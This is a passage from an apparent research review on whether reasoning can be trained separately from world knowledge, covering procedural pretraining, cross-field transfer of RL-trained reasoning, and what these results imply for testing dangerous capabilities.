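The pattern looks more like Thorndike's identical elements than formal discipline, since matching a bracket and recalling a partner both involve looking back for one particular symbol. Stack training cut sorting accuracy from 83% to 21%, and automaton training did not improve recall, whereas formal discipline would predict that hard exercise of any kind helps with everything. Greater variety also seems to help, because training on 16 types of bracket improved all four skills and training on 4 types improved only one.

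As with people, though, the shared element is easier to identify afterwards than to predict. Brackets that may cross, as in "( [ ) ]", also require a model to look back, but recall was only 7% after training on four types of them.

Jiang and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for the benefit. When they shuffled the symbols within each training sequence, recall fell back to 10%, so the benefit depended on the symbols' order and not just on which symbols appeared. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer removed most of the benefit, so training had done more than set the weights to a suitable size.

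### A rule that changes every time

A cellular automaton can demand something closer to reasoning. Here are three successive rows of the one that Jiang and colleagues used:

0 0 1 0 1 1 0

0 1 1 1 1 1 0

1 1 0 0 0 1 0

Each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Cells beyond the edge count as 0. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, except that a 1 between two 1s becomes 0.

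A reader who has never seen the rule can work most of it out. Three neighbouring cells can form eight patterns, and the step from the first row to the second shows what happens to every pattern except three 1s. The reader can therefore predict the first two cells of the third row, has to guess the third, and can then predict the other four.

Jiang and colleagues always used the same rule, so their networks could store it. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) changed the rule for every sequence. Their automata are 12-by-12 grids in which each cell has one of ten values, and a small neural network with random weights determines how each cell responds to its neighbours. The language model has to infer the new rule from the earlier grids and then apply it, because neither memorised facts nor rules from previous sequences can help.

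### On to ordinary text

Skill at these exercises matters little unless it helps with something else. Jiang and colleagues briefly trained models of about 124 million parameters on procedural data, then on web text, computer code or mathematics questions written in words. These models predicted as accurately as models without the procedural training, using only 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. For web text, 2.1 million procedural tokens replaced about 295 million tokens of text, or about 140 each.

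Each procedural token saved less web text when the model was larger. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 82 million procedural tokens saved 2.1 billion tokens of web text, or about 26 per procedural token. That is still worthwhile, since a computer can produce procedural data at almost no cost.

Lee and colleagues used 164 million tokens of automata and models with up to 3 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which for N tokens of text is

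exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))).

A perplexity of 14 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. Training first on automata reduced a 1.6-billion-parameter model's perplexity on web text from 14.7 to 13.8. The largest model, when then trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web pages, had about 6% lower perplexity than the ordinary model and reached the ordinary model's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast.

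Training first on automata even worked better than training first on ten times as much ordinary text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model begins by learning shallow patterns from text, whereas each automaton requires it to infer a rule. But every model then trained on billions of tokens of text, so a little more at the start added almost nothing new, which made ordinary text easier to beat.

The effect on school mathematics was much smaller. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their models on GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren, and let them try each problem 32 times. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. With a single try, it rose from 3.8% to 4.4%. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score after four tries rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but with one try it was about the same as before (15.0% against 15.4%). Extra tries help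 a model that gives more varied answers, so the larger gain may not reflect better reasoning. In programming, the differences from ordinary models were too small to be reliable.

### Do the gains hold up?

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment, in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, some on as many as 100 billion tokens, and gave them ten tests of reading, science, common sense and word prediction. Training first on crossing brackets raised the average score by 1.3 percentage points at 3 billion parameters and 0.6 at 7 billion. Training first on ordinary text for the same number of steps made almost no difference. In one pair of 3-billion-parameter models, the one trained first on brackets did slightly better after 63 billion tokens than the other did after 84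 billion.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that training on brackets did not consistently make models better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, although earlier researchers thought that brackets help because their nesting resembles grammar. The models did get better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text, whatever mixture of text they had trained on. This fits the recall results in the smaller networks and suggests that the brackets mainly taught the models to find information earlier in a text.

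In the same work, however, training on removing repeats lowered the average score by 7.2 points, although this had been one of the best exercises in Jiang and colleagues' experiments with text. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model can do this exercise by keeping a record of which symbols it has seen, without finding any particular one. That may explain why the exercise didn't help, but not why it lowered the score so much or why it had helped smaller models.

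Results also vary with a model's random starting point. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) trained models on brackets before six European languages, running each experiment three times with different starting points. They tested their smallest models on 48 combinations of language, bracket type and method of splitting text into tokens. Brackets helped in all three runs for 20 combinations, hurt in all three for 6, and gave mixed results for the other 22. English did best, with consistent gains in 7 of its 8 combinations, compared with 13 of 40 for the other languages. These models read only 655 million tokens, so the results may not hold for large ones. But Yamaguchi and colleagues ran most of their comparisons only once, and a half-point gain from a single run isn't very reliable.

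Richer procedural data may do better. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) used formal proofs built from 247 patterns of inference. In one pattern, the model is given the premises "if G then Q", "if F then P", and "G or F", and has to produce the next step, "Q or P". A program built each proof backwards from its conclusion, then made copies with different symbols so that the model couldn't rely on particular letters.

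A model with 254 million parameters, trained first on 2.5 billion tokens of proofs and then on about 100 billion tokens of text, averaged 87.4% on 17 tests of basic skills, such as manipulating strings, changing the form of words and understanding a passage. A model that began with brackets scored 80.3%, one that began with lists scored 76.8%, and one trained only on text scored 77.3%. However, Cheng and colleagues kept only tests on which at least one model with symbolic training reached 80%. This selection favours those models, so the true gap between the proof-trained and text-only models is probably smaller than ten points.

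The proofs also reduced perplexity by only 1%, while automata reduced it by 6% in Lee and colleagues' largest model. Cheng and colleagues' model was trained on about 400 tokens of text per parameter, and Lee and colleagues' on about 33. The benefit to general prediction may therefore fade as a model is trained on more text, even if some skills remain improved.

### What carries over, and where it sits

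Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, looked more closely at which skills improve. They trained small models on the stack task, then on text, and finally on questions that require several facts from supplied passages. Some questions require finding one fact before another. To answer "Where was the architect of this bridge born?", for example, a reader must first identify the architect. Other questions ask for a comparison, such as which of two bridges is older. Stack training improved answers to the first type but had no consistent effect on the comparisons. The largest gain on any set of questions was 3.9 points on a 100-point measure of how well the words of an answer match the correct one.

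A small change to the exercise removed the benefit. Suppose A and then B are added to a list, one item is removed, and C is added. In a stack, the newest item comes off first, leaving A and C. In a queue, the oldest comes off first, leaving B and C. Models trained on the queue version did worse on the questions than models trained on neither version, although they predicted ordinary text equally well. We wouldn't expect learning to manage a queue to make a person worse at following a chain of facts.

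Timing also mattered. Stack training worked best before any text, less well partway through, and not at all afterwards. It seems to have changed what the models learned from the text. If it had taught a separate skill, it should also have worked when added later. Some symbolic training can still help when developers mix it with text. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) reports better reasoning after adding planning, logic and equation problems to pretraining.

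Researchers have also tried to find the layers that carry the benefit by keeping some of the weights from procedural training, resetting the rest to random values, and continuing training. After training networks to copy lists, Jiang and colleagues found that recall reached only 19% when they kept every weight, but 99% when they kept only the attention weights. The feed-forward networks had evidently learned something that interfered with recall. They also combined attention weights from a network trained to remove repeats with feed-forward weights from one trained on the automaton. The combined network scored at least 80% on each of recall, sorting and both kinds of addition, which neither original network did.

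The two main groups disagree about which weights are most useful to keep for ordinary text. Lee and colleagues found that the attention weights accounted for most of the benefit on both text and code, and that keeping the feed-forward weights made results on web text worse. Jiang and colleagues agreed about code without comments, but found that keeping the feed-forward weights was more useful for text. The groups used different procedural data, which may explain the disagreement.

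If feed-forward weights that have never been trained on a fact can help a model with English, they must do more than store facts. That would complicate the division Lee and colleagues suggest, in which, roughly, attention does the reasoning and feed-forward networks hold the facts.

Lee and colleagues also looked for attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern. Such heads let a model continue a sequence it has seen before. Models trained on automata had 22 times as many of them as untrained models. This shows that the skill can develop without language, but a comparison with untrained models can't show whether automata develop it better than text does.

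### Learning by reward from the start

Procedural pretraining still trains a model to predict the next symbol. Han and colleagues think this is the problem, because models learn shortcuts from prediction that later reinforcement learning may not remove. They would therefore use reinforcement learning from the start, beginning with their symbol games.

Han and colleagues take their main precedent from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players and then improved through reinforcement learning. AlphaZero skipped the imitation and became stronger. The two programs also differed in other ways, so Han and colleagues ran a controlled test on a small 9-by-9 board.

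1. One program learned only by playing for reward.
2. A second learned only by imitating games of the top 100 players. The reward-trained program beat it every time.
3. Others imitated the same games and then trained for reward, with a penalty for departing too far from what they had imitated. The program that had never imitated anyone won 66% of games against one with a mild penalty and 92% against one with a strong penalty.

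The penalty explains much of this result. Developers often use one with language models, because without it a model may drift into gibberish that happens to earn a high reward. Han and colleagues accept that, with no penalty and unlimited training, both kinds of Go program could end up playing equally well. Their test shows that staying close to imitation makes a program play worse, but not that imitation does permanent damage.

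Go is also unusually well suited to training by reward, because a computer can tell who won and players need no facts beyond the rules. Most importantly, the winning program could only play Go. It had learned a great deal without world knowledge, but the experiment didn't test whether any of it would transfer.

In a second experiment, Han and colleagues trained a language model to pick which of four vectors is at right angles to a given one. For [−2, −1, 0], the answer is [0, 0, 2], because multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives zero. The model began at 89% on the test questions. After training to imitate answers shown without any working, and then training for reward, it scored 100% on the training questions but only 80% on the test. After training for reward alone, it scored 94% on the training questions and 93% on the test. Imitation had taught it to answer immediately,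 and it didn't go back to working in steps. This supports their argument about shortcuts, but the model had already been trained on a vast amount of text, so the experiment doesn't test learning by reward from the start.

Training a model to reason in language from scratch is much harder. A model with random weights has to produce a good answer by chance before anyone can reward it. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about 10^46 possible ten-token answers, compared with 10^10 for a vocabulary of ten symbols. This is why Han and colleagues want to begin with small games. They leave open which games would work and how to carry the skill into language, and they concede that narrow games might teach habits that don't transfer. Among other evidence, they cite the finding that children who learn programming improve at mathematics and other reasoning, but such studies need the same care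 over control groups as those of chess and music. Programming is also a poor example from a safety point of view, because a model that learned it from ordinary code would learn a lot about computers too.

### Tiny networks that only solve puzzles

A few systems use no language at all. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained a two-layer network with only 7 million parameters on such puzzles. The network starts with a provisional answer and repeatedly improves it.

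1. It combines the puzzle, its current answer and a set of internal values, and uses them to update the internal values several times.
2. It uses the updated values to revise the answer.
3. It repeats both steps, up to 16 times.

The network solved 45% of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% in its successor, ARC-AGI-2. It outperformed most large language models of the time with less than 0.01% of their parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of a competition based on these puzzles, lists the work as the winner of the competition's paper award.

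The loop seems to matter more than the details of the network's design. The network is a simpler version of an earlier model that used two small networks working at different speeds. According to *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), later analyses suggest that the earlier model succeeded largely because of repetition, not the two speeds. A small network can partly make up for its size by taking more steps.

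This network is much closer to reasoning without world knowledge than a language model trained first on brackets. It also differs from small reasoning models trained on a large model's answers, which inherit facts as well as skill. But its inputs and outputs are all grids, so nobody can ask it about a patient or a contract, and that limits how far it can be compared with a language model.

It isn't clear how general its skill is, even within puzzles. The training used many altered copies of each puzzle, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) asks whether the score reflects general reasoning or habits suited to this collection combined with extra computation at test time. Researchers could learn more by using Jiang and colleagues' method to keep the network's middle weights, attach new inputs and outputs, and see whether it learns an unrelated kind of problem faster than an untrained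 network.

### Facts arrive with the language

In all the language experiments, ordinary text supplied nearly all of the training data. Lee and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 600 tokens of text for every token of automata data, so its training included facts about history, chemistry and people, as any other language model's would. The experiments show that procedural data can give a model a useful head start, but they don't produce a general reasoner without world knowledge.

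The head start makes training more efficient, but it may work against the safety goal of keeping a model ignorant. Predicting web text well requires facts, so a model that reaches a given perplexity with less text may also be learning facts faster.

Yamaguchi and colleagues came nearest to removing the facts when they replaced the web text with code and mathematics. The benefit of starting with brackets then fell from 1.9 points to 0.2. This could mean that the skill needs ordinary text to develop, but a model that had read only code and mathematics was badly prepared for the tests anyway, because they were in English and covered subjects such as science and common sense.

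Lee and colleagues hope eventually to pretrain models entirely on synthetic data, then teach them language from a small, carefully chosen collection of text. They leave open whether automata can replace text in pretraining. Even if they can, a model must learn language to use facts in a prompt, and it will learn some facts along with the words. It can't learn what "umbrella" means, for example, without learning something about rain. Careful selection could leave out text about power grids and viruses, but the model would still learn about the everyday world.

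Drexler's aircraft designers avoid this difficulty because they work only from formal descriptions and never read English. AlphaZero and the tiny puzzle network suggest that systems without world knowledge can do well on a single kind of formal problem. Drexler's proposal requires a system that can handle a new kind when given the rules. Researchers could test for this by training a model on thousands of formal systems and no text, then giving it the rules of one it had never seen.

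## Does training a model to reason in one field improve it in others?

Developers train models to reason mostly on mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. They hope the training will also improve reasoning in fields like medicine and planning, where checking is harder. Drexler's plan depends on something similar, since his specialists must reason about facts that people supply only after training. Unlike the models trained first on brackets or automata, the models in most experiments on this kind of transfer have already read vast amounts of ordinary text. These experiments therefore test whether reasoning transfers between fields a model has at least read about, which should be easier than transfer to a field it knows nothing about.

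### Imitation and reward

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that developers had trained to reason. They used three groups of tests: mathematics, other reasoning (such as programming, science and planning), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. For each group, they calculated the average relative gain over the model's original version:

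ΔR = average of (R_model − R_base) / R_base,

where R is the score on one test. Their Transferability Index compares this gain with the gain in mathematics:

TI = (ΔR_group / ΔR_math) × 100.

If a model's mathematics score rises from 40% to 60%, a relative gain of 50%, and its programming score rises from 30% to 33%, a relative gain of 10%, the index for programming is 20. A negative index means the model got worse at the other tasks as it got better at mathematics.

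Many of the models got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Training method was the best predictor of a model's index. Models trained by reinforcement learning (RL) had a higher index than models fine-tuned to imitate worked answers, whatever their size or design.

These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's correct worked answers. The other tried the problems itself and received a reward when its final answer was right. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

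| Test | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false answers | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The index makes transfer look larger than it was. On other reasoning tasks, Huan and colleagues report an index of 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for imitation, but their published scores give about 84 and 86. Most of both figures comes from the planning test, where a low starting score makes the relative gain large. Without that test, the index falls to about 15 for RL and to zero for imitation. On tasks that need little reasoning, RL's index of 29.3 also comes mainly from one test with a low starting score, and it drops to about 5 without that test. Imitation's index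 is about −40 either way. So RL on mathematics seems to have helped other reasoning somewhat and left performance on tasks that need little reasoning mostly intact, while imitation seriously damaged it.

Huan and colleagues suggest that RL does less damage because it changes the model less. They measured how far each copy's average internal activity had moved from the original's. On mathematics, it moved 8.5 units after RL and 19.2 after imitation. But on the tasks that need little reasoning, where the scores differed most, it moved almost equally far, 36.9 units after RL and 38.2 after imitation, so the amount of change can't be the whole explanation. The kind of change may matter more. On mathematics problems, RL mainly altered how the model used connecting words such as "but" and "so", while imitation altered its use of many words unrelated to the task.

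### Six fields compared

Training only on mathematics can't show which other fields would make good training material. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, tables and "simulation", which means predicting what a program will output without running it. They used RL to train a separate copy of a model on 3,000 problems from each field, then tested every copy in all six fields. They did this with models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

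Models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in almost any field. They barely improved at logic, simulation or tables unless they had trained on that field directly. Training in other fields also raised scores more on easy tests than on hard ones.

Neither of the old theories easily explains this pattern. If training strengthened a general reasoning ability, training on mathematics should have improved performance on logic puzzles. If it only improved components that the two fields share, the benefit should run both ways, because practice in either field would train those components. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest instead that the models already had skills in mathematics, code and science from extensive pretraining, and that almost any reasoning practice could bring those skills out. On their account, the models still had to learn how to solve logic puzzles because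 pretraining had included few of them.

One 32-billion-parameter model that other developers had trained mainly on mathematics scored 89.8% on a standard mathematics test but only 0.5 out of 100 on "zebra puzzles", in which the solver uses clues about neighbours to work out who lives in which house. A model of the same size that Cheng, Hao and colleagues had trained on all six fields scored 86.0% on the mathematics test and 45.2 on the puzzles. The near-zero score may partly reflect trouble with the required answer format, but if so, the mathematics training hadn't fixed that either.

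Training on all six fields together worked about as well in each field as training on that field alone, and sometimes better. For each field, the combined set contained the same 3,000 problems as the separate set, plus 15,000 from the other five. The result therefore shows that the fields don't interfere much with one another, but not that varied problems work better than the same number from one field.

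### Easy problems and shortcuts

The choice of problems within a field also affects transfer. In the six-field study, replacing a broad set of mathematics problems with harder ones raised the score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered the score on a set of easy programming tasks from 82.3% to 73.1%. Scores on harder programming tasks barely changed, and the score on one of two tests on tables improved.

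*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why a model may need easy problems. The model's task is to follow a chain of links. For example, the input might list A→B, B→C and C→D in jumbled order, mixed with the links of a second chain. Starting from A, the model has to name the last item, D. It earns a reward only for the final answer and isn't shown the steps.

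Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a simple network learns to follow the links one at a time if enough of its training problems start near the end of a chain. A network that starts at C can reach D by luck, and the reward makes it more likely to move forward along a link. That move also solves chains longer than any it has trained on. If nearly all the problems start far from the end, the network learns almost nothing, even after very long training. The proof covers a single-layer network with simplified attention, so it doesn't establish how many easy problems a large model needs, but it shows how training on final answers alone can produce a general method.

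A model can also learn a method that works only on its training problems. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), models had to evaluate nested expressions, for example by doubling 2, squaring the result and adding 1. If an intermediate result often happens to equal the final answer, a model can learn to copy it instead of calculating the answer. It will then do well on problems with the same coincidence and fail on others.

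Yang and colleagues compared models given all their earlier working with models given only the part of the problem they were solving. With enough training, both did well on problems like those they had trained on. When problems needed modestly more working, accuracy collapsed in the models given everything but stayed high in the others. This is a point in Drexler's favour, because giving a system only the information it needs might improve its reasoning as well as limit its knowledge. However, someone has to know what information the system needs, which is easier for nested arithmetic than for aircraft design.

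### The same lessons, opposite results

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested both models on 14 tasks outside mathematics. On 8 of these tasks, one model improved and the other got worse. The table gives some of the scores before and after training, in per cent.

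| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Programming contests | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Some of the eight differences are tiny. On a test of medical knowledge, Qwen gained 0.9 points and Gemma lost 0.5. Google had also already trained Gemma to follow instructions, while Qwen had only been pretrained. Gemma gained much less in mathematics too. The results show that the starting model matters a great deal, but they don't show which of its features matter.

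Results can conflict even for the same model. Huan and colleagues had used the same version of Qwen, and the 48,000 problems came from their collection. They found that RL slightly improved Qwen's ability to follow instructions, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that it fell by 6.6 points. Before either group trained it, Qwen scored 10.7% in Huan and colleagues' tests and 54.3% in Cheng, Huang and colleagues', on what is nominally the same planning test. The low score inflated Huan and colleagues' index, and it probably reflects how they ran or marked the test more than Qwen's ability to plan.

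One of Qwen's failures shows that training can make a model fail a task it still has the skill to do. The prompt asked for five facts about axolotls, which the model had to request from a program in a fixed format. Before training, Qwen made one correct request. After training, it made the same request, then invented further conversation with the program and asked again, which the test marked as wrong. It could still use the tool, but now tended to keep writing after the request.

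Imitation again did more harm than RL. Gemma got worse on all 14 outside tasks after imitating worked answers, and Qwen got worse on ten. The answers came from a larger Qwen model, so they may have been closer to Qwen's usual output than to Gemma's. Both models scored 0, worse than random guessing, on a test that requires a "yes" or "no". They had presumably stopped answering in the required form, so these scores exaggerate the loss of reasoning ability.

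### How training could change the choice of strategy

Cheng, Huang and colleagues think RL mainly changes which strategies a model chooses. They collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions before training and 16 after, and another language model sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used an efficient search in eight answers, compared every pair of items in six, and used a third method in two. After training, it used the efficient search all 16 times.

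About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. But the original model may already have had these strategies. If a model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is about a 44% chance (0.95^16) that it won't appear in 16 answers.

Their theory divides an answer into two stages. The model first chooses a strategy z for a problem x, then uses it to produce an answer y:

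P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z).

RL rewards every strategy that leads to correct answers in training, and the effect spreads to new problems that the model represents in a similar way. For a given new problem, let S be the set of strategies that training favours most and M the set of strategies that would actually work. If training continues long enough, the chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes

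P₀(S and M) / P₀(S),

where P₀ is a probability under the original model. In other words, the model drops everything outside S and keeps its old preferences among the strategies that remain.

Suppose a model has three strategies for a new problem and chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training it on mathematics raises the combined probability of the first two above the initial 0.8.

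- If the new problem needs the first strategy, the chance of choosing it rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.
- If it needs the second, the chance rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375.
- If it needs the third, the chance falls from 0.2 to zero.
- If either the second or the third would work, the chance falls from 0.5 to 0.375, even though training favoured one of them.

The model can still fail after choosing the right strategy. If it carries out the second strategy correctly 80% of the time, its success rate on a problem that needs that strategy rises from 24% to 30%.

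The theory also explains why imitation can do more damage than RL. RL keeps every strategy that works in training, while imitation keeps only those used in the worked answers. If those answers always use the first strategy, the model loses both the second and the third.

These results depend on several assumptions.

1. All tasks draw on one fixed library of strategies. Training can change how often the model uses a strategy but can't add a new one.
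2. The model's internal representation of each problem stays the same throughout training.
3. The representations of the training problems are independent of one another, and the model is flexible enough to learn the right answer to each.
4. Training continues until the probabilities settle. A penalty discourages the model from departing from its original behaviour, but the penalty is extremely small.
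5. For the success rates, practice at carrying out strategies in training doesn't change how well the model carries them out on the new problem.

Real training violates at least some of these assumptions. Huan and colleagues found that a model's internal activity changes during training, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues stopped their main runs after 200 steps, when scores were still rising. We should therefore expect a neglected strategy to become rare more often than it vanishes.

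Even so, some losses are severe. One programming problem is to sum the differences between every pair of numbers in a list of up to 100,000. Sorting the list first makes this quick. The original Qwen solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and code together, it failed all 1,024 because every program it wrote was too slow. On another problem, the same training raised successes from 0 to 74.

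A model can improve on average while losing the ability to solve some problems. On the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen's single-attempt success rate rose from 16% to 33% after training on mathematics, but the share of questions it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. The fall is weak evidence because it comes from two questions, one of which the original model had answered correctly only three times and the other only once. On a planning task that Qwen had rarely solved, its single-attempt success rate rose from 4% to 10%, and the share of problems it solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%.

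The theory is somewhat like Thorndike's theory of identical elements, with strategies as the elements. It adds competition between strategies, which explains how practice can do harm, as when W. practised judging rectangles and got worse at other shapes. But like Thorndike's theory, it can explain almost any mixture of gains and losses after the fact, in this case because Cheng, Huang and colleagues didn't measure which strategies each benchmark needs or how closely its problems resemble the training problems. To predict transfer, someone would have to measure both before training.

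### Unfamiliar programming languages

A new programming language is a good test of whether a model can reason with knowledge that people supply, because the model already knows how to solve the problem in a familiar language and the prompt contains the new language's rules. In early 2025, Han and colleagues tested their six models on Brainfuck as well as Befunge. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and add or subtract 1. Computers store the letter K as 75, so a program has to raise a cell to 75 to print it.

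The best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct Brainfuck programs for printing two-letter words 71% of the time and for copying five characters 95% of the time. It wrote correct programs for sorting a list of five items only 1% of the time. None of the other models exceeded 13% on any of these tasks. Han and colleagues thought o1 did better because OpenAI had trained it extensively with RL to reason, though o1 differed from the others in many ways.

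Newer models do far better in unfamiliar programming languages when they can use tools. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short programming problems in Python and in five obscure languages. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the obscure languages, even with full documentation and error messages. A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) gave models a workspace where they could save files and run unlimited tests. Averaged over four of the languages, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Four weaker models solved between 11% and 66%.

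The two strongest models often avoided writing in the obscure language. For Brainfuck, they wrote Python programs that produced the Brainfuck code. In one case, Opus first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated about 24,500 characters of working code. Python let it name memory cells and reuse pieces that worked, so it didn't have to keep track of every cell. The table gives GPT-5.4's results on Brainfuck under increasingly helpful conditions.

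| Conditions | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2.5% |
| Documentation and up to five rounds of error messages | 6.2% |
| Workspace and unlimited tests, but no generating code from another language | 36% |
| Workspace, unlimited tests and any method | 99% |

GPT-5.4's reasoning carried over very well, but mostly because it found a way to turn the unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. A system that knew only the obscure language's rules couldn't do this, because it wouldn't know Python. For Drexler's plan, the third row may be a better guide than the fourth.

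Weaker models needed more than advice. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate the code and test it in pieces left its score on Brainfuck unchanged, at 12 problems out of 80. Giving it a small library of Python tools, based mainly on Opus's work and containing no solutions, raised its score to 64, the same as Opus's, so Sonnet had apparently had trouble building the tools. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, went only from 4 to 7 with the same library, apparently because it had trouble using the tools. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, a hint was enough because people could already carry out the solution.

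### More recent models

Models released since then are much better at handling new situations. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the grid puzzles, puts a model in an unfamiliar environment where it must work out what to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 99.9% on this test and was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model had improved both at exploring such environments and at learning how to solve them.

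The same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. It had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Nobody had written solutions to those open problems that the model could recall, so it can reason beyond its training examples. But developers train models heavily on mathematics, so this is evidence of transfer within a practised field more than between fields.

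The ARC-AGI-3 result is closer to evidence of transfer between fields, because the model had to work out how each unfamiliar environment worked. But OpenAI attributes the model to heavy investment in pretraining, RL and alignment, so the score doesn't show that practice in mathematics or code produced this skill.

### Predicting dangerous abilities

The subject of a model's training data is a poor guide to which other abilities will improve. After training on mathematics, Qwen got better at planning and Gemma got worse, so a safety test on one model can't be relied on for another. After training any model on something harmless, such as mathematics, developers need to test directly whether it has become better at something dangerous, such as designing a pathogen.

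Small gains at each stage of a project can also greatly raise the chance of completing it. Suppose a dangerous project has five stages, each of which needs the second strategy from the earlier example. If the model always carries out the strategy correctly and the stages are independent, the chance of completing all five rises from 0.3^5 to 0.375^5, or from about 0.24% to 0.74%. This chance triples even though the chance at each stage rises by only a quarter, so a test of single stages could make the change look unimportant.

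A low score isn't very reassuring unless testers have given the model all the help a determined user could. GPT-5.4 appeared to have almost no ability in Brainfuck until it had a workspace, and Sonnet appeared equally weak until it had a stronger model's tools. Testers should therefore allow tools, many attempts and expert assistance. They also shouldn't rely on other training having removed an ability, since a rarely used strategy may still appear in one attempt in a thousand, and further training could make it common again. Someone who can try repeatedly and recognise a success may need only one, even though a model that succeeds so rarely is of little use to a business.

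The six-field results offer some hope for knowledge restriction. The models had seen little logic, simulation or table work in pretraining, and training in other fields hardly improved their performance on these tasks. If developers could keep a dangerous subject equally unfamiliar to a model, training on mathematics and code might do little to improve its performance there. But a subject like virology overlaps with medicine and ordinary biology far more than a zebra puzzle does with algebra, so a model trained on many texts in those fields may already be familiar with it.

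## Does a trained model hold knowledge and reasoning separately?

The transfer experiments measured what models can do, but not how they store facts and reasoning skills. If the two occupy different weights, developers might be able to remove the facts from an ordinary model and keep the reasoning. Rare facts take up far more space than reasoning seems to, which is a clue that the two may be stored separately.

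### How much space a fact takes

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses founding years to explain why some facts are hard to compress. If a museum could have opened in any year from 1500 to 2025, there are about 500 possible answers, and storing the right one takes log₂(500), or about 9 bits. A model that learns museums nearly always opened after 1900 needs only about 7 bits for each year, but it still has to store them separately for every museum, so a million museums take about 7 million bits. Contingent facts like these therefore take more space with each one added. A method for deriving answers takes far less space and doesn't grow with the number of answers, since a program of a few lines can multiply any two numbers.

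Li cites earlier experiments estimating that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 3 billion parameters could hold between 0.75 and 1.5 gigabytes of facts, even if it stored nothing else.

Li put 1,311 factual questions to models whose developers have published the weights. The questions ranged from well-known facts to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. For 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the results fitted the line

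accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + constant,

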